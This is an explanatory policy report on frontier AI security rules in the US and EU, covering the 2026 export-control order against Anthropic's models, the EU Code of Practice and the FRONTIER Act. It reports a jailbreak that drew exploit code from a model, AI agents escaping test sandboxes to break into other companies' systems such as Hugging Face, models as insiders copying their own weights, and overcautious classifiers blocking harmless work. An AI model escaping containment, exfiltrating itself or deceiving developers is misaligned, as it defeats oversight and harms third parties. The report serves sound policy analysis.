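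Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework's text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records. It sued four agencies on 1 September, arguing in its *Complaint* (2026) that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies cannot find out why they were excluded. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that a few days later more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

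On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that the government had to provide. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners both before and after the framework was finished. The government cited only a draft of the executive order as the programme's legal authority.

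The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security and that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. The national security exemption covers only classified material, but in August the official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified the framework since then, or the framework may discuss the classified threshold. By early November there was no sign that a court had ruled on the exemptions.

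There are reasonable grounds for keeping some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and attackers could use a list of partners to work out where to look for early access. These reasons apply much less to the basic procedure, such as what the government promises to do with a model and how a company can challenge a decision.

### The order of 12 June

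Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter.

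The Commerce Department can use this kind of letter to require one company to get a licence for particular exports, without first writing a rule for the whole industry. In 2022 it used such letters to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling some advanced chips to China. The 2026 letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreign nationals inside the United States, whom export law can also cover. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

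The department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why this was new. An earlier rule had covered model weights, but the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. And it used a regulation tied to particular countries to restrict every foreign national. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department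 had exceeded its powers, but the department lifted the controls before a court decided the question.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the department removed the controls on both models, which had been in place for 18 days, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

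### Did the order improve security?

The clearest improvement was to Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also started a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, set up round-the-clock monitoring of the reports, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

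These measures mostly make it harder for customers to misuse a model. They do not make the weights harder to steal, reduce how many employees can access them, or improve the sandboxes where Anthropic tests its agents. Anthropic's models had been entering other organisations' systems during tests since April, but nobody had noticed yet.

The danger that prompted the order may also have been small. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

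The order left people who had been using Mythos 5 for defence without it for at least two weeks. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Overcautious safeguards can hinder defenders too, as Hugging Face found in July.

Anthropic might have built the classifier without an order, since developers routinely fix jailbreaks that researchers report. It is not publicly known whether the department asked the company to do so before issuing the order. If the department did not ask, a request may have achieved nearly as much as the order did.

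Government checks that focus on release can miss risks from a developer's own testing, as happened with OpenAI. The government worked closely with the company before the public release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to Forlini (2026). The main attack on Hugging Face, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part, had begun the day before. It came from OpenAI's own tests, and checking what customers could do with the model would not have made those tests safer. The framework was not finished then, so this is not a fair test of it, but the executive order also focuses on release.

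### Is the review still voluntary?

A developer can still legally decline the review. But the executive order's statement about mandatory licensing applies only to its own section on frontier models, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export law ten days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A more cautious legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that national security scrutiny and damage to a company's reputation could make participation close to mandatory.

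OpenAI's behaviour supports this view. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It described the limit as a short-term step. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products in one evening, though it may also have had its own reasons for caution.

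In its letter of the same day, the Commerce Department cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases as a reason for easing the controls, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's promises were formally voluntary, but it made them while the government was deciding when the company could sell its best model again.

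But the June order came even though Anthropic had been working with officials on the new approach for weeks and had let the government test models for nearly two years. Companies are therefore under pressure to stay on good terms with officials without knowing exactly what will satisfy them. That gives them little guidance on which security measures to buy. A licensing system would at least have published conditions.

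Anthropic had already been in a separate dispute with the Defense Department, which labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, a federal judge ruled that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in contract talks, not a response to a credible threat. Courts can restrain this kind of pressure, but a developer may lose a lot of business while waiting for a ruling. No company is known to have refused the new review, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.

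### Objections from Congress and the administration's reasons

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested those models by the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what would get the controls lifted. Without such criteria, other developers could not tell whether their own models might be put under controls next.

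They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for identifying an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House hearing that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, after the Hugging Face break-in. In the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked for public standards, a way for companies to appeal, and an explanation of how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also wanted Congress to put the review process into law.

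The senators' main warning was that customers who cannot rely on American models will switch to Chinese ones. A business that builds a product on Fable 5 has good reason to worry about losing access overnight, and running an open-weight model on its own computers avoids that risk. The senators' evidence was weaker than their reasoning. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but that reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched. They also cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model, though the problem there was developers' safeguards rather than a loss of access.

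The administration has given reasons for both its light and its heavy measures. In the executive order, Trump argued that burdensome regulation would stifle American innovation, but that agencies and companies must work together on the security problems advanced AI creates. When access to Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The department said it had assessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong users and was satisfied with the safeguards.

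Speed is the best argument for such powers. If a jailbreak really had opened a dangerous hacking tool to the public, waiting months for a new rule would have been reckless. But the government can act quickly in an emergency and still be required to publish its criteria, show the company the evidence and review the order by a deadline. As far as the public could see, the June order included none of these requirements.

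## What security do laws already in force require?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models from theft, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that do not. California requires large developers to publish how they protect their model weights, but does not specify how strong the protection must be. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 that would add outside audits. No regulator is known to have fined a developer for weak security under any of these laws.

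### The European duty to protect models

The EU's AI Act covers developers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

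Article 55 of the act (reproduced by activeMind.legal) requires developers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but for models released before then, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

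The act does not define "adequate". *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage on the European Commission's website, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data, and controlling both digital and physical access. This minimum standard is vague. For example, it does not specify how many employees may have access to a company's weights.

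The security duty protects the model, so it applies more to theft of the model than to an AI agent's attacks on others. The duty to reduce systemic risks is more relevant to agents. The European Commission counts cyberattacks and loss of control among those risks in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### The Code of Practice

A code of practice, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Developers can use it to show that they comply until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what companies promise when they sign its safety and security chapter.

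A company starts by writing a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include non-state outsiders comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, and who already have extensive hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, including senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. The code also counts AI models as possible insiders, since they might try to copy out their own weights.

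The outsiders closely resemble the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The code does not name states, but the goal must also cover "other expected threat actors". A frontier developer could hardly claim not to expect interest from foreign intelligence services. It could still argue that it needs to stop only their routine operations, or that no company can stop them alone.

The code is stricter about insiders than at least one signatory's own policy. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. By August it had signed the code, whose definition of insiders appears to include them. To comply, Anthropic may therefore need defences that its own policy does not require.

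The code then lists security measures, each with an objective. Under these measures, a company:

- keeps a register of every device and location that stores weights it has not published, and sets alerts for copying to unmanaged devices
- encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and uses confidential computing "as appropriate"
- limits how many people can reach the weights directly, and checks permissions at least every six months
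- runs background checks on staff who might get access, and periodically tests their integrity
- keeps models in sandboxes and checks training data for tampering
- hires people to attack its systems, and has a security team that responds to alerts

Many of these measures also appear at RAND's SL2 and SL3, and confidential computing comes from SL4. The code gives few numbers. It specifies encryption strength but not how many people may have access or how much data may leave the system. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can add protection in stages as a model becomes more capable. This lets companies adapt their defences as attacks change, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has to judge whether each substitute is good enough.

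The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download the open-weight model instead. As open-weight models improve, more closed models will become exempt. The clause doesn't specify how to compare two models when one is better at hacking and the other is better at biology, so a company could choose the comparison that suits it.

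### What the AI Office gets to see

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time they release it. The report must describe the Security Goal, every security measure in place and how the measures meet the goal. It must also explain how far the measures follow guidance such as RAND's. A company that has replaced a listed measure must justify the substitute. The report must include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

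The Commission can therefore learn much more than Congress learned from its letters. The public learns less, because companies publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can remove details that would help attackers. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company's security is adequate or whether the AI Office has examined it closely.

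A signatory must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, and Samwald and colleagues count the exfiltration of weights as such a breach. The deadline is two days if the model's involvement seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Both periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, and OpenAI took about a week to learn this in the Hugging Face case.

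### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

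Signing the code is voluntary. Meta, which did not sign, is still legally required to protect any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU, and must show by other means that its protection is adequate. Signatories get less paperwork and more certainty about what the Commission expects. Bertuzzi says they can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

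Unlike the White House and Seoul promises, the code is backed by a legal duty, so a company that ignores it is still bound by Article 55. Companies keep some of the flexibility of a voluntary promise because they write their own goals. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that signatories may need time to implement the security measures in particular, because the code appeared only weeks before the duties began.

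### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to developers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models and require developers to reduce risks. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer told The Next Web that developers can be fined for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking a test.

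Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is the fine. But Article 93 of the act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that does not comply can be fined.

The Commission made its first formal requests in late August. It asked some leading developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not name the companies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it.

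OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their break-ins by 31 July, Reuters reported (Foo, 2026). They later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office's questions to leading developers included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

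Representative Casar had reached the same judgement about the companies' answers to Congress a month earlier, but had no power to demand more. The European requests are therefore a useful test of whether legal force gets better answers, though the result is not yet known. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

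The AI Office may struggle to check technical claims from companies with far more staff. In June, 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reports. It can get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency and from a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting in October on loss of control. American pressure may also make the Commission cautious. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

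The new powers may already be affecting access to models. The Next Web reports that in June Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model with the EU, which had been asking for months. The Commission has been able to require access since August. Anthropic agreed before then, perhaps because it knew the power was coming, so the case does not show how much difference compulsion makes.

### The research exemption

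It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. The act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research before release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. OpenAI's research prototype, which played a large part in the attack on Hugging Face, was not on the market. If the exemption is read broadly, a developer could test such a model carelessly without breaking the act.

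The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But OpenAI and Anthropic meant to run their tests in closed environments, and the act does not specify what happens if a model gets out of one. The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may fall under the act.

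Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, called the Commission's position "not enough for legal certainty". He said the EU will need to update the act if the exemption does protect escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, argues that the law should not leave a gap when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

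The release dates may help the Commission in OpenAI's case. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, before the attack peaked. If that release included the EU, the model was already on the market there at the peak, and the Commission could argue that the exemption no longer covered tests of it. OpenAI might reply that it was testing a different version from the one it had released.

The question will probably come up again. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The exemption could also weaken protection against theft. A developer's most valuable weights often belong to an unreleased model, and if the act does not cover that model, Article 55 does not require the developer to protect it.

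### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to describe how they protect their model weights. An earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have required them to protect the weights. The legislature passed it about a year before SB 53, but it did not become law.

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. The bill would also have required the ability to shut the model down, an outside audit every year from 2026, and a system for reporting, within 72 hours, incidents such as the theft of weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it targeted models by size and cost rather than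 by how risky their uses were, and could give the public a false sense of security.

If a thief copied weights from a poorly protected server, SB 1047 would have let the state argue that the protection was unreasonable, whatever the company had promised. Under SB 53, the state has to show that the company failed to publish what the law requires, made a false statement or broke its own framework, so a company that had promised little would be hard to penalise. But "reasonable" would have been as uncertain as the EU's "adequate", and courts might have needed years to settle its meaning.

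### The state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, closely follows the Californian law. Illinois's SB 315 does too, but it was still awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three measures.

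| Law | Status | Weight security | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Adequate protection | Five days for a serious breach, under the code | Security reviews "as appropriate", under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published description | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | $1 million per violation |
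| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Published description | 72 hours | None | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed; unsigned in June 2026 | Published description | 72 hours | Required for large developers | $3 million for a repeat violation |

A fine of one million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that must publish a framework. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a company found to have lied about its security might lose customers. But the threat of a fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for expensive defences.

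SB 53 gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. California's attorney general can seek a fine if a company does not follow its own framework, so a company that promised two-party approval for access to its model weights would have to require it. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises in ways that are hard to enforce. The Illinois audits would make broken promises easier to find.

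Employees may also notice when the published description is wrong. California protects employees who report certain dangers or violations, and requires large developers to let them report anonymously inside the company. The Future of Privacy Forum found similar protections in the Illinois bill. The EU's AI Office runs its own reporting tool for people who work with AI developers.

The definition of a critical safety incident may matter more than the reporting deadlines. In California, the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would probably not have to tell the state if a foreign intelligence service quietly copied its model. The New York and Illinois measures also generally require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The European code is much stronger because exfiltration alone can trigger a report.

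The break-in at Hugging Face probably did not count as a critical safety incident under California's law either, since nobody is known to have been hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count even without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and California could reasonably disagree about whether the agents' behaviour met that test.

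### Early evidence of effects

The laws' clearest effect so far is on what companies publish. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the law's definition of a catastrophe. These documents show that companies have responded to the law, but not that any company has made its model weights harder to steal.

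An early dispute showed how much the wording of a framework matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The argument under SB 53 was therefore about what OpenAI had meant to promise, rather than whether the protection was reasonable, as it would have been under SB 1047.

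Incident reporting is harder to assess. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, so the European system has produced at least one report of a major incident. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its emergency services office will not publish anonymised summaries until 2027. The summaries should show whether developers report anything, but a low number could mean either that few incidents happened or that the law's definition of an incident excluded most of them.

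The laws did not prevent the break-ins of 2026. California's law was in force when the first known break-in happened in April, and the EU's duties had applied for eight months. But the Commission could not yet impose fines, and California does not require developers to contain their agents to any particular standard. A fairer test of the European rules would compare developers' security before and after the Commission began asking questions, using the reports that companies send to the AI Office. Those reports are confidential, so the public may not learn the results until the Commission publishes its findings or brings a case against a company.

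## What would the bills before Congress add?

The main AI security bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would make large developers follow a published plan for protecting their model weights, pay outsiders to check whether they do, and report a theft of weights within 72 hours. It might also create the first federal minimum standard for weight security, depending on regulations that a new official would have to write. Other proposals would require a way to shut models down, hold developers liable for carelessness, or punish foreign thieves. None of them had become law by early December 2026.

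### Which companies the FRONTIER Act would cover

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much broader draft in June. The stand-alone bill, H.R. 9925, draws on that draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. Obernolte introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but many of the bill's provisions were already in the June draft.

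The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including later fine-tuning. California uses the same threshold.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
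| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

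The bill tests a company's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, and the company must pass both tests to move up a tier. A start-up that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report a theft of its weights, but it would not need a security plan or an auditor, even if its model were as dangerous as OpenAI's.

The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would keep smaller companies exempt as computing gets cheaper. But training methods are becoming more efficient, so a future developer may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Only Congress could then extend the rules to that developer.

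### The security plan

A large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework within a year of the bill becoming law, and follow it. The framework would have to explain how the company handles nine subjects. One is cybersecurity to protect nonpublic weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". Others include responding to incidents and deciding whether to use a new model inside the company.

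This part closely resembles California's law, under which a company can comply by making modest promises and keeping them. The FRONTIER Act would go further by creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The regulations would have to address all nine subjects, and the under secretary would have to review them at least once a year.

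The bill would let the under secretary make these minimum requirements strict or nearly empty. The regulations could set a minimum standard by requiring every framework to commit to a particular level of protection, such as RAND's SL3. Or they could remain a disclosure duty, requiring each company to describe its encryption, access limits and staff vetting but letting it decide how strong they should be. A future administration could therefore tighten or loosen the rules without going back to Congress.

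It is also unclear whether the government could fine a company for falling short of the minimum requirements. The fines are for violating the section of the bill that lists the nine subjects, and that section does not mention the regulations. A company could argue that it owed no fine because it had covered every subject. A court might reject this argument, since it would leave the minimum requirements with little force, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

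A 180-day deadline is short for regulations that require public comment. The under secretary could save time by borrowing from the detailed standards that RAND and CAISI were preparing in the summer of 2026. The new office would need staff who understand frontier AI security. The bill lets it charge fees to cover the cost of registering developers, but provides no other funding.

Companies could still weaken their frameworks, but they would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change. The rule would matter most for companies that have dropped commitments without a clear reason.

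### Audits and assessments

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The auditor could see the company's records and systems and talk to its staff, though the company could forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

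An auditor who finds that a company has kept a weak promise has to give it a good report. To address this, an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether a very large developer's framework and practices were good enough to control catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

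The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a company stores a model. An assessor could therefore examine weight security if a stolen copy could help someone cause a catastrophe. Losing a commercial lead to a foreign competitor would not count as a catastrophic risk, but the company would still have to report the theft.

Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors would find this test hard to apply. They might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent assessors could easily disagree. A very useful model could also pass with weaker security than a less useful one, even if theft of either would be equally dangerous.

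The assessor would send each report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not get it softened before the government saw it. The company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommended fixes, and the assessor would have another seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. After a theft or another serious incident, the under secretary could also order an extra assessment.

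Assessors would have a legal right to the information they reasonably needed, a right that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did not have. The disadvantage is that assessors, auditors and the under secretary's office would all hold sensitive details of how several companies protect their weights.

The bill leaves the under secretary to write rules on when a company must make the fixes that an assessor recommends. Assessors would have their own reason to be strict, because they could lose their licences if a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. However, they would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless assessment would carry less financial risk for them.

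The assessments could start late. A very large developer would have a year to hire an assessor once the department had licensed one that could take on a client. If the department took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, no company would need an assessor until about 18 months after the bill became law. If no qualified organisation applied for a licence, the assessments would never start. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, to report every year on whether there were enough assessors and how independent they were.

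### Reporting a theft

Accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights without permission would be a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, whereas California requires that someone be hurt. Every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, would have to report such an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

The 72 hours would start when the company learned enough to have "a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. This could help when investigations are slow, as OpenAI's was after the Hugging Face break-in. An official might argue that early alerts from OpenAI's security systems gave the company grounds for that belief well before it was certain.

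The FRONTIER Act also makes "loss of control" of a model a critical safety incident but doesn't define the phrase. It probably covers agents that break out of a test and attack another company, though a developer could argue that it hadn't lost control because it could still turn them off. The people who got into Claude Mythos Preview in April used the model but didn't reach its weights, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report their access.

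### What a late report could cost

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If a thief copied a developer's weights and the developer reported the theft 30 days after the deadline, it could be fined at most $30 million for the delay. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that is 0.6% of revenue.

If the company took three years to earn the $5 billion, the fine would be 1.8% of an average year's revenue. The European Union can fine a developer 3% of annual turnover, which would be $150 million for a company that earned $5 billion in a year. An American fine for late reporting could reach that amount only once the report was 150 days late. A fixed daily fine is a minor expense for the largest companies but a serious threat to small ones. For a developer that had earned $50 million in three years, a $30 million fine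 would take 60% of that revenue.

The theft is not itself an offence by the developer. A company that followed its framework and reported on time would owe nothing, even if the framework was poor and the theft was easy. If the company had broken its framework, it could owe much more than $30 million. For example, if it had promised that two people would approve all access to the weights but ignored that rule for a year, the maximum would be $365 million. The Justice Department or a participating state attorney general would have to sue, and a court could impose much less.

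As in California, the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. Daily fines encourage a company to report a theft quickly, but they discourage it from confessing later, since a company that has hidden a theft for a year could face a fine of up to $365 million. A guaranteed discount for companies that come forward late would reduce this problem, but the bill does not include one.

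### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order the suspension or restriction of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to development and internal use as well as public release, and it could depend on whether the company had particular security measures in place. For example, the secretary could stop a company from running a dangerous model until it had secured the weights. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

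A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and would last for at most 45 days. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would require written findings and last for 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after new findings. Companies could not challenge an order in court until it was final, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose several weeks of business before a judge could consider most of its objections.

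Even so, the bill would give companies more protection than Anthropic had against the export-control order of June 2026. An order would have to describe the danger, set a timetable and state the conditions for lifting it. The company would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decided the danger was too urgent.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another order like the one in June, because the department could give a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would get access to the model.

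An emergency order probably could not have dealt with the Hugging Face break-in because the incident, though serious, came nowhere near causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill has no specific rule on isolating AI agents during tests, though the under secretary might be able to add one through the minimum requirements. An assessor could also recommend better isolation.

### What the bill would preempt

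The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, some state laws. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois measures. States could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive incident reports and sue under the federal law.

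Developers would benefit from having one definition of an incident and one deadline. The federal rule on weight theft would also be stricter than California's. But states could no longer demand more in these areas if the federal rules turned out to be weak, and the preemption has no end date.

The meaning of "new" is unclear here. It might exempt existing state duties, or it might cover any duty that the federal law does not impose. The bill does not delay preemption while companies prepare their federal frameworks. If it overrides existing laws, there could be a gap of up to a year when California could not make developers disclose how they protect their weights and the federal duty had not yet begun.

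The three areas do not include direct security requirements, so a state might still be able to pass a law like California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required reasonable protection for weights. The state could not, however, make companies hire auditors to prove they complied. Developers would probably argue that the federal system rules out such a law, and the courts would have to decide.

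### How the June draft differed

The earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also covered subjects such as jobs, education and research. Its rules for frontier developers were weaker in some ways and stronger in others.

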